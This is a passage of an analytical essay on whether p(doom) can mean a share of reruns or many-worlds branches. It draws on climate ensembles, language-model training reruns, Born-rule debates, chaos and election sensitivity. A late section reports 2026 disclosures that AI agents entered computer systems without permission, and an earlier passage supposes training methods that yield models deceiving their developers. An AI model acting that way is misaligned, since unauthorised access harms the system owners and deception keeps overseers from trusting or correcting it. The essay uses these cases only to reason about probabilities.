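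All thirty runs show strong global warming, but that doesn't make its probability 100%. Kay and colleagues gave every run the same greenhouse gases, which from 2006 followed a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5, so no run could include people deciding to burn less coal than the scenario assumed. An ensemble of AI futures designed the same way would fix in advance what governments and companies do, but most people who ask for a p(doom) want those decisions to vary.

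The runs also began with essentially the same ocean, which matters because the deep ocean can retain the effects of its starting state for thousands of years. The project's successor, the CESM2 Large Ensemble, starts its 100 runs from several different ocean states. *Decadal Prediction Large Ensemble Project* (Yeager 2018) describes an ensemble that varies the starting date instead, with 40 runs of about ten years from each of 62 dates between 1954 and 2015. Each starting date has its own share of runs with, say, a warm decade in Europe, just as each branch point would have its own share of catastrophes.

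Climate scientists can compare their reruns with what happened. None of the thirty runs reproduced the full surface cooling observed in the Southern Ocean and the eastern tropical Pacific over recent decades. This could mean that the model is wrong or that thirty runs are too few. If the model produced such cooling in 10% of runs, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the thirty would show it. For the Southern Ocean, Kay and colleagues link the mismatch to the model's weak uptake of heat by the ocean. More runs of the same model would reduce the sampling error but would not correct that weakness.

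Using many different models doesn't turn the fraction into a probability either. Kay and colleagues compared their runs with 38 climate models from an international archive, which they call an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever the modelling centres contributed. Many of these models share components, so they are not independent, and the fraction that give a particular result depends partly on which centres took part. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hájek gives the example of a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that he has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet. The same caution applies to the fraction of published AI scenarios that end in catastrophe.

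Weather forecasters turn a fraction of model runs into a usable probability by checking it against their archives. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states and count the runs that produce rain. The raw fraction is often a poor guide, because the runs tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the real weather. Suppose it rains in 35 of 50 runs, or 70%. If it rained on 240 of 400 past days with the same fraction, a calibrated forecast would be 60%.

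The correction needs those 400 days. Someone could build a simulation of AI companies and governments, run it 1,000 times and find a catastrophe in 150 runs. The 15% would be a fact about the simulation, and it might have been 5% or 40% if the programmer had made alignment a little easier or harder. Researchers could test parts of the model against past data, such as the pace of spending or the number of serious incidents. But they couldn't correct the final figure in the same way, because they would have no record of many histories, some that ended in catastrophe and some that didn't.

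Reruns of AI training are closer to the subject, and they repeat the real process instead of simulating it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All the runs used the same English text, code and training settings. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which changed the models' initial parameters and the order and grouping of the text.

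At each size, the models mostly reached similar scores on multiple-choice tests and went through the same phases of learning at about the same points in training. They agreed less on individual questions. By the end of training, their agreement as measured by Cohen's κ was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of answers by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Rerunning the training therefore produced a model that was about as capable but often got different questions right.

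In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the error spiked suddenly during training and the final scores were outliers. None of the 40 smaller runs did this. It is reasonable to read the two in ten as evidence of a propensity in this training recipe, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat it. But with only ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of such spikes is wide, from about 3% to 56%.

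The figure also applies only to that recipe at that size. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost, though they mention another team that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds. More training runs could show whether the largest models vary in the same way. Whether a model leads to a catastrophe also depends on who uses it, what they connect it to and how others respond, and training with a new random seed doesn't rerun any of that.

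## Can quantum branches be counted or weighed?

The branch claim defines p(doom) as a share of the futures described by many-worlds quantum mechanics. Whether that share has a definite value depends on what a branch is and how to measure a group of branches.

### Superposition and decoherence

A detector that measures an electron's spin along a vertical axis always registers either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of the up and down states. Each part has an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the part's weight. If the amplitudes are about 0.95 and 0.32, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and physicists who measure many such electrons find about 90% up and 10% down. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result equals its weight.

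Between measurements, the quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. If that equation also applies to the detector, the detector joins the superposition, with one part reading "up" and another reading "down". Anyone who looks at the detector joins it too. Textbooks avoid this by adding a rule that a measurement makes the state collapse to one of its parts. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed leaving that rule out and accepting that both results occur, which is the many-worlds interpretation.

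In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders (2022) borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Wallace. Two beams of light pointing in different directions are a superposition in the electromagnetic field, but nobody describes them as one beam with no definite direction. Similarly, on Everett's view, a detector in a superposition of two readings has become two detectors, each with a definite reading.

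The parts of a superposition can interfere with each other. Suppose a particle can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits, with an amplitude of +0.1 through one and −0.1 through the other. The amplitudes cancel, so the particle never lands there, although either path alone would give it a 1% probability of doing so. As long as paths can interfere like this, their weights don't behave like probabilities.

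For large objects, decoherence suppresses interference almost at once. Air molecules and light bounce off the detector's pointer and leave in different states depending on where the pointer is. The two parts could interfere again only if all those differences were undone, which in practice never happens. For a speck of dust, even the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe is enough to suppress interference. So branching happens constantly and everywhere, even when no physicist is present.

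### Why the number of branches is ambiguous

Decoherence makes interference tiny without removing it entirely, and no particular level of interference marks the point where one branch becomes two. Dividing space and time more finely gives more branches, until the parts are so small that they interfere noticeably. Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* quotes Wallace's conclusion that the question of how many branches there are "does not, ultimately, make sense".

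Even if we could count branches, the count would depend on irrelevant events. Suppose a measurement has result A with weight 0.9 and result B with weight 0.1, and each result starts as one branch. B's share by counting is then 1/2. If a second device splits the B branch into ten equal branches, B's share by counting rises to 10/11, or about 91%, although nothing has made B more likely. Each of the ten new branches has weight 0.01, so B's total weight is still 0.1. If A later splits into 1,000 branches, B's share by counting falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%, while its weight is still 0.1.

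If B is an AI catastrophe, the share of branches containing B could change because somebody left a Geiger counter running in one set of futures, splitting them into more branches. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, follows an argument of Wallace's that this is inconsistent as well as odd. If B had a probability of 1/2 at first, and every B branch remains a B branch after the later split, the rules of probability require that B still have a probability of 1/2.

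Someone who counts branches can repair the inconsistency by dividing probability equally at each split. A then keeps 1/2, and each of the ten B branches gets 1/20. But this rule ignores the original weights, so it conflicts with experiments. If the A-or-B measurement is repeated 100 times, with two branches each time, fewer than one in a billion of the resulting branches contain 20 or fewer B results, but those branches have 99.9% of the weight. Physicists who run such experiments see about 10 Bs, as expected from the weights, rather than the roughly 50 expected from counting.

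### Making the count agree with the weights

Saunders proposes a different way to count, modelled on one the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used in 1877. Boltzmann wanted to compare how many microscopic arrangements of a gas fit different descriptions of it. The arrangements vary continuously, so he divided the range of possible positions and motions into cells of equal size and counted the cells. Using smaller cells multiplies the count for each description by the same factor, so the ratios between the counts stay the same.

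For branches, Saunders chooses a small amplitude τ and divides the quantum state into histories that each have that amplitude. Histories that don't interfere combine like the perpendicular sides of a triangle, so their squared amplitudes add up. A group of N histories therefore has a total weight of Nτ², and the ratio between the numbers in two groups is the same as the ratio between their weights:

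N(A) / N(B) = weight of A / weight of B.

In the example, if each history has a weight of 0.01, A contains 90 histories and B contains 10. If each has a weight of 0.001, the numbers are 900 and 100. B's share is 10% in both cases, and splitting B further doesn't change it.

Saunders also argues against ordinary counting, on the grounds that a sensible measure should change gradually as the state does. Real detectors are never perfectly aligned with the electrons they measure, so an electron prepared as "up" always has some small amplitude for "down". Suppose "down" has a weight of one in a trillion. Ordinary counting gives it the same share as if its weight were one half, because the apparatus produces the same number of branches for each result. The share would drop to zero only if the weight were exactly zero.

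The proposal assumes that we can divide the future into parts of equal amplitude without making them so fine that they interfere. It also treats those parts as equally probable. Saunders concedes some merit in the complaint that this assumes probability from the start, but replies that amplitude is a natural choice because it determines the structure of the quantum state.

Khawaja objects that decoherence already determines, if vaguely, what the branches are. Wherever we set the limit for acceptable interference between branches, the number of branches that meet it doesn't generally follow the amplitudes, so equal-amplitude parts of the state are not branches in the usual sense. He also doubts that a sudden change in the count matters, since an arbitrarily small change to a quantum state can alter whether it has one exact energy, and physicists don't object to that.

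Saunders's method gives a legitimate meaning to the remark that "in fifteen out of a hundred timelines we don't make it". If we divide the future into 100 parts of equal weight, 15 of them end in catastrophe. But we need the weights to make this division, so the method can't independently show that weight is the right thing to measure.

### Bets on branches

On the many-worlds view, both A and B will happen, so it is unclear what B's 10% could be a probability of. Saunders suggests that each of us belongs to one of many histories that have been alike so far, and that we don't know which. He also has an answer that doesn't depend on our not knowing this. A person whose successors will face different futures can't prepare fully for every future, so it makes sense to spread resources among them, as people do when they buy insurance against an uncertain loss.

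This explains why many-worlds has room for something like probability, but not why its size should match the weights. The physicist David Deutsch proposed an answer in 1999, which Wallace later strengthened. Their argument concerns the preferences of a rational person who knows the quantum state and can choose between bets. In outline:

1. Start with a measurement whose two results have equal weight. One bet pays £100 on A and another pays £100 on B. If the apparatus erases its record of the result after paying, both bets lead to the same quantum state, in which half the weight has a richer person in it. A rational person has no reason to prefer one route to the same state over the other, so she should value the two bets equally.
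2. Now return to weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Let a second device split A into nine branches of weight 0.1, without changing anyone's reward. Wallace's principle of "branching indifference" says that a rational person doesn't care about such a split for its own sake.
3. There are now ten branches of equal weight, and the reasoning in the first step applies to any pair of them. The person should therefore treat all ten alike. Nine of them are A branches, so a bet on A is worth the same to her as a bet with a 90% probability of winning.
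4. Some weights, such as 1/√2, don't divide exactly into equal parts. A further principle, that very small changes in the state shouldn't reverse a clear preference, extends the result to these weights.

Someone who satisfies the full set of principles will rank bets by expected benefit, using branch weights as probabilities. The argument needs the second step because the first covers only equal weights. Someone who counts branches would object to the second step, because splitting A raises A's share of the branch count from 1/2 to 9/10.

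### Uncertainty about which branch you are in

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue for the Born rule without using preferences. They consider the period after a measurement has split the world but before the experimenter has looked at the result. Each branch then contains a copy of her, and no copy knows which branch she is on, even if she knows the complete quantum state.

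Their main assumption is that changes only to the environment shouldn't affect the probabilities someone assigns to results in her local system. For two branches of equal weight, they use two detectors that display card suits. The first shows a heart or a diamond, and the second shows a club or a spade.

In the original set-up, one branch has a heart and a club, and the other has a diamond and a spade. If someone rewires the second detector to show the opposite suit, one branch has a heart and a spade, and the other has a diamond and a club. Rewiring the second detector changes only the first detector's environment, so a heart should have the same probability in both set-ups. The original heart-club branch would then be as probable as the rewired heart-spade branch.

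The probability of a spade should also be the same in both set-ups, because the first detector is part of the environment when the question is about the second. So the original diamond-spade branch is also as probable as the rewired heart-spade branch. The two original branches must therefore be equally probable, with a probability of 1/2 each.

Sebens and Carroll extend this result to unequal weights and conclude that the Born rule is the only rational way to divide credence among branches. As in the argument from bets, they treat a heavier branch as several lighter ones of equal weight.

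They also describe a case where their principle disagrees with counting. Alice's device measures an electron with equal weights for up and down while she isn't looking. If the result is up, Bob's device measures a second electron, also with equal weights. The up branch therefore splits in two, leaving branches with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Counting raises Alice's credence in "up" from 1/2 to 2/3 while she waits, purely because Bob's electron was measured. Under Sebens and Carroll's principle, her credence should stay at 1/2.

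This argument applies less directly to a forecast, because it concerns someone who has already branched. Sebens and Carroll accept that an idealised experimenter who knows the quantum state and the laws has nothing to be uncertain about before she branches. They still think the rule can guide her decisions in advance, and p(doom) would need that extension of the argument.

### Critics of the weights

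Kent argues in *One world versus many* (2009) that branch weights can exist without having any role in rational decisions or in testing theories. For example, a programmer could duplicate a simulated world and label one copy 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the labels affect nothing inside the simulation, its inhabitants have no obvious reason to base their bets on them.

The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because amplitudes determine how the quantum state evolves and whether its parts cancel or reinforce each other. But this physical role doesn't show that a rational person should care about amplitudes, which is Kent's main point. He thinks one can coherently reject some of Wallace's principles. For example, a person might decide to protect her worst-off successor, however little weight that successor's branch has.

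A related worry is that the arguments for the Born rule are circular. Physicists ignore small interference terms when they identify branches. Kent argues that justifying this by the terms' low probability amounts to using the Born rule to define what exists. Saunders replies that we can include the measuring device in the model and check, without mentioning probability, whether the small terms affect the position of its pointer.

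Many-worlds also needs to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics. If 100 measurements can each come out as A or B, there is a branch on which every result is B, and its inhabitants will conclude that the Born rule is false. Saunders compares them to people struck by lightning several times who are convinced that someone is out to get them. In a large enough universe, misleading runs of results happen to somebody even if there is only one world. *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud, 2011) similarly argues that Kent's worries affect single-world theories too, and that his own alternative account of randomness has conceptual problems.

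The two cases are similar, but a believer in one world can say that we are *probably* not among the unlucky, while a believer in many worlds can say so only if low weight means low probability. So the reply works only if an argument like Deutsch and Wallace's or Sebens and Carroll's succeeds.

Khawaja goes further and defends a form of counting. His rule is to count the branches that fit your evidence when you observe the result. If you keep your eyes shut until B has split into ten, your credence in B should be 10/11. The rule avoids the earlier inconsistency because it applies at only one moment.

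His main argument is that counting makes your successors as accurate as possible. Let δ be your credence in B. The one successor on the A branch has a squared error of δ², and each of the ten on the B branches has a squared error of (1 − δ)². The total is

δ² + 10(1 − δ)²,

which is smallest at δ = 10/11, where it is about 0.91. A credence of 0.1 gives a total of 8.11, which is much worse. But if we multiply each successor's error by the weight of their branch, the total becomes 0.9δ² + 0.1(1 − δ)². This is smallest at δ = 0.1, so the argument depends on whether every successor counts equally.

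Khawaja thinks they should, because a pain on a low-weight branch hurts as much as the same pain on a high-weight one. He finds it extreme to require someone to cause unbearable pain to millions of low-weight successors for the benefit of a handful of high-weight ones. He also says that having a vague number of branches doesn't rule out counting them. If the acceptable ways of dividing branches give B a share between, say, 60% and 90%, a person could have an equally imprecise credence.

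Franklin (2024), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, replies that branch counters confuse two kinds of frequency. Experimenters learn probabilities from how often a result occurs in the sequence they observe, which is a frequency along one branch. Nobody observes the proportion of branches on which a result occurs, and Franklin questions whether that proportion is even coherent, since branches, like clouds, may have no definite number. Relying on observed frequencies therefore gives no support to counting across branches.

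Khawaja's point about pain is harder to dismiss, and someone who cares equally about every successor can consistently reject branching indifference. But counting branches doesn't help anyone who wants to define p(doom) as a share of them. If counting is the right guide to belief, many-worlds leads us to expect experimental results that physicists don't find. Khawaja accepts this and treats it as a problem for many-worlds. Defining p(doom) as a share of branches assumes that many-worlds is true, so anyone who defines it that way needs to weigh branches instead of counting them.

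### If many-worlds is false

Physicists disagree about whether many-worlds is true. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, discusses two rival families of theory that also aim to describe a real physical world. Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation so that a superposition randomly reduces to one of its parts. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state guides their motion. Ridley thinks both face serious problems with special relativity, and that there is no direct experimental evidence of collapse.

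Collapse theories are designed to reproduce the Born rule, so a future with a total weight of 0.15 on many-worlds has a chance of about 15% on a collapse theory. Only one future happens on a collapse theory, but exact reruns from the same state can end differently. A claim about the share of reruns that end in catastrophe would therefore replace the claim about branches, with almost the same number.

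Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, so a share between 0 and 1 requires a measure over the particles' possible starting positions. The usual choice is the squared amplitude of the quantum state for each arrangement of particles. The equations of motion preserve this measure over time, which is how the theory recovers the Born rule. But the theory's defenders still have to justify this choice, and anyone who reruns a deterministic world from a rough description has to justify a similar one.

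| Interpretation | What follows from the exact present state | What a 15% share means |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds | All the branches, with the same weights each time | The branches with a catastrophe have 15% of the weight |
| Collapse theories | One future, which depends on chance | The chance of catastrophe is about 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | One future, which depends on the particles' positions | The starting positions that lead to catastrophe have 15% of the measure |

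A person who is wrong about many-worlds could therefore keep roughly the same figure and would only have to stop saying that the other futures exist.

### The version of the claim that survives

If many-worlds is true, the catastrophe share is best understood as the total weight of the future branches that contain a catastrophe by the stated date, divided by the weight of the branch they split from. The division matters because our present branch is a small part of a larger quantum state. If our branch has one millionth of the weight of some earlier state, and its continuations with a catastrophe by 2050 together have 0.15 millionths, the share is 15%.

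Like the rerun claim, the branch claim needs a stated branch point. A rough description of the present covers many present branches, and the share is then an average over them, each counted in proportion to its weight.

The definition of catastrophe has to be coarse enough to classify each branch. "Fewer than 1% of today's population are alive at the end of 2050" works well, because a branch that satisfies it will almost always still satisfy it however finely we subdivide the branch by microscopic details up to that date. A definition that depended on the path of a single electron inside a chip might not work, because the paths could still interfere, and then their weights wouldn't add up as probabilities do.

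Loss of human control is harder to classify than extinction because some branches will be borderline, with humans in charge of some things and AI systems in charge of others. If clear catastrophes have 12% of the weight and borderline cases have another 4%, the share is between 12% and 16%. Permanent loss of control is also hard to classify because a branch on which humans have lost control by 2050 may later split into futures where they regain it and futures where they never do. The state of the world in 2050 is therefore not enough to classify that branch. The speaker can either follow its later branches or replace "permanent" with a condition that can be met by 2050, such as humans no longer being able to shut down the AI systems.

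## How soon do quantum branches come to differ in ways that matter for AI?

Quantum branches differ in microscopic ways from the moment they split. For p(doom) as a share of branches to be, say, 15%, some of those differences have to grow until they change whether an AI catastrophe happens. If none of them affected anything larger than a speck of dust before 2050, almost every branch would have the same human history until then, and the share with a catastrophe by that date would be very close to 0% or 100%.

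The share of quantum branches that end in AI catastrophe would hardly ever be exactly 0% or 100%, because quantum theory gives a tiny weight to freak events, such as every chip in a data centre failing in the same second. Those branches have too little weight to matter. The useful question is whether ordinary quantum events can move the share well away from both 0% and 100%, and how long that would take.

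### From molecules to coins

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that quantum events are the source of almost everything we call random. They start with a model of colliding balls. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact sideways speed, so when two balls approach each other, how far off-centre they will hit is slightly uncertain. Because the balls are round, a slightly different point of contact sends them off at a different angle, and the uncertainty in their positions grows as they travel to the next collision.

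If the balls have radius r and travel an average distance l between collisions, an initial uncertainty Δb grows after n collisions to about

Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ.

The quantum uncertainty in a billiard ball's position is initially about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, smaller than a proton. Each collision multiplies it by about 70, so after eight collisions it is about as large as the ball's radius. Quantum uncertainty then affects even which ball takes part in the next collision. At the speed Albrecht and Phillips assume, one metre per second, this takes about eight seconds.

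| System | Initial uncertainty (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions until quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | about 4,250 times | fewer than one |
| Water | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 times | fewer than one |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70 times | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 times | 25 |

In air, the initial uncertainty is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule, so the formula breaks down and gives a negative number of collisions. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness in air and water is quantum. The bumper car example is less convincing, because real bumper cars have drivers who steer.

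They then try to trace the uncertainty in a coin toss back to molecules. Nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, possibly because molecules jostle the channels that let charged particles into nerve cells. If the hand and the flick each move at 5 metres per second, the uncertain timing of the toss and catch makes the flight time uncertain by about 0.7 milliseconds. The coin in their model turns more than 600 times a second, so its final position is uncertain by about half a turn, enough to make heads and tails equally likely.

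That is much faster than people normally toss coins. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would amount to about 0.03 of a turn, enough to decide only tosses that were already close. Variation in the strength of the flick might add the remaining uncertainty, but the model doesn't include it. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that they have probably neglected significant factors, and they offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument.

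Albrecht and Phillips conclude from such cases that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. They can't check every case, but they point out that a single counterexample would refute them. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested one: people can bet sensibly on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can change. They reply that such bets are fair only if nobody chooses the digit with its value in mind, and that the choice depends on quantum noise in somebody's brain or in a roulette wheel.

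This reply explains why a long series of bets would break even, but not what a person's 10% credence in a 7 means when the digit is already fixed. Albrecht and Phillips also limit their claim to the probability of data given a theory, which leaves out the probability that the theory is true. Much of the disagreement about p(doom) is over theories, such as how training shapes a model's goals, so their argument doesn't make p(doom) a quantum probability even if they are right about coins, dice and roulette.

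Also, a quantum event can decide a coin toss without changing what happens to a civilisation. It can affect history only if something amplifies it and nothing averages it away. If quantum events decide each of a million tosses, the sequence of heads and tails will vary enormously between branches, but in about 95% of branches by weight, between 49.9% and 50.1% of the tosses will be heads. Similarly, the molecules in a room follow different paths in different branches while the air pressure stays practically the same.

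### From molecules to weather

The atmosphere strongly amplifies small disturbances. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's observation that errors in forecasting a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside and below them faster still, so a very small disturbance grows very quickly at first.

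In the doubling map, halving the initial error always gives one more step of accurate prediction. In the atmosphere, each improvement in precision seems to add less time than the last. Palmer imagines a weather model that is accurate for seven days and repeatedly halves the size of the smallest region it can represent. If errors at each new scale grow twice as fast as at the last, the first halving adds 3.5 days of accurate forecasts, the second adds 1.75, and so on, so no number of halvings can extend the forecast beyond 14 days. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the equations of fluid motion have this property.

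Computer experiments give a similar figure. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran groups of ten forecasts whose starting states differed by a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty. For one winter event, the forecasts for day 15 differed from one another almost as much as random samples of weather for that time of year. One predicted extreme cold across most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe, but northern Europe had the severe cold instead.

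A tenth of today's measurement uncertainty is still far larger than the jostling of molecules. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, tested whether that jostling is enough by itself. Their simplified model of turbulence represents the flow at each size of eddy with a single number. They gave many runs the same starting state and varied only the molecular noise. With conditions typical of the air near the ground, eddies larger than about 10 centimetres became random after

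3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3) seconds,

where ℓ is the size of the eddy in metres and ε is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy, here 0.04 in metric units. The formula gives about two seconds for an eddy 10 centimetres across, and about 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. Nobody has confirmed this in real air, and current computers can't simulate the full equations in such turbulent conditions. But if it's roughly right, and if Albrecht and Phillips are right that the motion of air molecules is quantum in origin, branches that split at breakfast have different gusts of wind before lunch.

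The flap of a particular butterfly's wings might still have no effect of its own. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) used a similar model to follow disturbances at scales small enough for viscosity to damp them. These disturbances shrank at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and could become indistinguishable from molecular noise before they could grow. The branches still diverge, because the noise differs between them everywhere at once. Two copies of the model with identical starting states but different noise drifted apart.

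Some researchers dispute the two-week limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports starting states that allow accurate forecasts for considerably longer. It defines the limit as the point after which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast's error, not as the time two nearly identical states take to diverge.

Machine learning also calls for caution here. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models forecast well but mostly fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. In conventional physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

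Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that leave out small and fast processes. An AI model called Pangu-Weather gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it ran in 24-hour steps, but tiny disturbances grew slowly. In the version with one-hour steps, they grew much faster, at a rate closer to that in the physics-based models, but the forecasts were useful for only two days. A simulation of society trained on monthly statistics might have the same weakness. It could forecast trends well and still make history look less sensitive to small accidents than it is.

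For AI catastrophe, it makes little difference whether the weather in different branches diverges in two weeks or two months. Even if errors doubled only every three days at every scale, they would grow a trillionfold in about four months. But the climate would stay much the same, as it did in the climate reruns that began with tiny differences in temperature. A quantum event in November could give Moscow a warm January in some branches, but only within the range of mild spells that Moscow has anyway.

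Differences in weather soon lead to different people being born. A shower that delays a couple by a few minutes can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so within a year or two, most babies born in one branch would have no genetic double in another. These people would have limited influence on AI by 2050, because the oldest would be in their early twenties, and the adults who run governments and AI companies for most of that time are already alive.

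### Would it change an election?

In 2024, participants in an online debate tried to quantify how much quantum events affect politics. They asked whether an observer who knew everything about the present, but not how future quantum events would turn out, could be more than 99.9% sure who would win the 2028 US presidential election. If not, future quantum events would leave at least a 0.1% chance that the observer's prediction was wrong.

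One argument for a quantum effect above 0.1% starts with the forecasters' uncertainty. Suppose their estimate of the margin between the parties is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes. If quantum events account for 10% of the variance, they contribute a standard deviation of 24 votes, and all other factors together contribute one of 72.

Suppose the other factors favour one party by 72 votes, which is three standard deviations of the shift that quantum events cause in the margin. The probability that quantum events reverse the result is then about 0.13%. With a lead of 144 votes, it drops to about one in a billion.

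However, the probability of a reversal is about 10% when averaged over all the leads that the other factors might produce, because quantum events often decide near-ties. Even if quantum events accounted for only one part in 100,000 of the variance, the average would still be about 0.1%.

The 10% was an assumption, and an average over possible elections can't tell us whether this one will be close. People who expect quantum events to matter therefore need to identify ways in which they could change the result. The debate produced several:

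- **Weather.** In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Okaloosa County gave him 52,186 votes and his opponent Al Gore 16,989. If two inches of rain had reduced both totals by 1.8%, Bush's lead would have shrunk by about 634 votes. But rain that heavy is rare there in early November, and so are elections that close.
- **Illness.** At a death rate of 3% a year, typical of 75-year-olds, the probability of dying within four years is about 11%. If quantum events decided one in a hundred of those deaths, for example by causing a mutation that led to cancer, that would be about 0.1% for a single candidate. Younger candidates have a much lower risk, and candidates are probably healthier than other people their age.
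- **Assassination.** Four US presidents have been killed in office. In July 2024 a gunman fired at Donald Trump from about 150 yards and narrowly failed to kill him. A change in the wind might have been enough to alter the result.
- **Deliberate randomness.** A donor could use a quantum random number generator to choose a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning $1 million into $1 billion, and promise any winnings to one candidate. If the money raised that candidate's chance of victory from 50% to 100%, the plan would add 0.05 percentage points overall. The assumption that money can guarantee victory is generous.

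Sceptics replied that other events may compensate for one that looks decisive. If a candidate dies, the party nominates someone else, and the same party may win because economic conditions and party loyalties haven't changed. A candidate who survives a shooting may soon die of an undiagnosed illness. To show that a gust of wind decided an election, we would need to trace all its effects up to polling day, including those that cancel each other out. An all-knowing observer might also see patterns in society that no human forecaster has found.

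Randomness in individual votes also largely cancels out in a big electorate. If each of 100 million people voted by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of the margin would be only 10,000 votes, whereas Joe Biden won the popular vote in 2020 by about seven million. Nearly all voters are far more predictable than a coin, so independent quantum events in their brains would have an even smaller effect. To change a national result that isn't very close, a quantum event has to lead to something that moves many votes in the same direction, such as a hurricane, a scandal or a candidate's death.

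On balance, the case for more than 0.1% seems stronger, because one such route is enough to exceed that threshold. But the election could exceed it even if nearly all branches had the same result. If one party won in 99.5% of them by weight, the remaining 0.5% would be five times the threshold. Quantum events would need to have a much larger effect to produce a catastrophe share of 15%.

### What could vary in the development of AI

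Suppose the branch point is today. Within a few years, branches could plausibly differ in:

- who holds office in countries that regulate AI, especially after close elections
- which accidents happen, such as a fire at a chip factory or a mistake by a tired engineer
- who works where, since a missed train or a chance conversation can change who joins a company, who leaves and who starts a rival
- when researchers make discoveries, including whether a safety technique arrives before or after the models that need it
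- how individual AI models turn out, if developers choose the random numbers for training with a device that measures physical noise.

Other things would probably stay the same. Quantum events after today can't change the mathematics of training. If a certain method reliably produces models that deceive their developers at a certain scale, it does so in every branch where somebody uses it at that scale. Chance events also can't easily change the economic incentives, because thousands of companies want cheaper labour and several governments want a military advantage. If one company had bad luck, its competitors could take advantage of it.

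Random numbers in computing can belong to either group. Many programs calculate them from a seed, and if an engineer set the seed before the branches split, the numbers will be the same in every branch where nobody changes it. The training run might still vary a little, because small timing differences between chips can change the order in which they add numbers, and therefore how they round them. But even runs with different seeds usually produce about equally capable models that differ on individual questions, as van der Wal and colleagues found with small models.

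Whether these differences change the catastrophe share depends on how closely matched the important factors are. Suppose that, on average across branches, a dangerous capability arrives in 2031 and the safeguard against it in 2032, and that each date varies independently with a standard deviation of six months. The safeguard would then come first in about 8% of branches by weight. If the safeguard arrived in 2034 on average, it would come first in only about 1 in 90,000. Meetings, illnesses and elections could vary just as much in both cases, but they would rarely reverse a three-year gap.

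More time also allows differences to build up. A new government may appoint a different regulator, who approves a different merger, which changes which company leads the field five years later. The share of branches with a catastrophe by 2027 might therefore be close to 0% or 100% even if the share by 2050 is not. But competition can keep pushing branches back towards the same result, so they won't necessarily become steadily less alike.

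### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered computer systems without permission. These incidents offer a rough test of how soon branches come to differ in ways that matter. Several developers had similar incidents within months, which suggests that some such intrusion was likely in most branches starting from, say, the beginning of 2025. The date and the victim probably depended much more on chance. This is an inference from the only history we can observe.

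Both could be true if, for example, each of the four developers independently had a 60% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026. At least one incident would then occur in about 97% of branches by weight, but all four developers would have one in only about 13%. Someone who knew that an intrusion would happen would still have little idea which company would be responsible or whose systems its agents would enter.

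The four developers train their models in similar ways, give agents similar tools and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they were not fully independent. If a shared practice caused the incidents, the four incidents are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be, although a practice common to the whole industry would probably also be common across branches. One company's disclosure may also have led others to search their own records. That would explain why the disclosures came close together, but the intrusions would still have happened.

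Catastrophe may be less robust to differences between branches than intrusion is. An intrusion needs only one agent at one company to go wrong, while a catastrophe probably also needs people to fail to stop it. Their response may depend on details that vary between branches. If the first serious intrusion shut down a hospital and killed patients, governments might impose strict controls within weeks. If it affected a little-known software company, they might do nothing. Almost every branch could therefore contain an intrusion, while the share containing a catastrophe could depend on whose systems the agents happened to enter.

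## Is a share of reruns or branches anything more than a credence?

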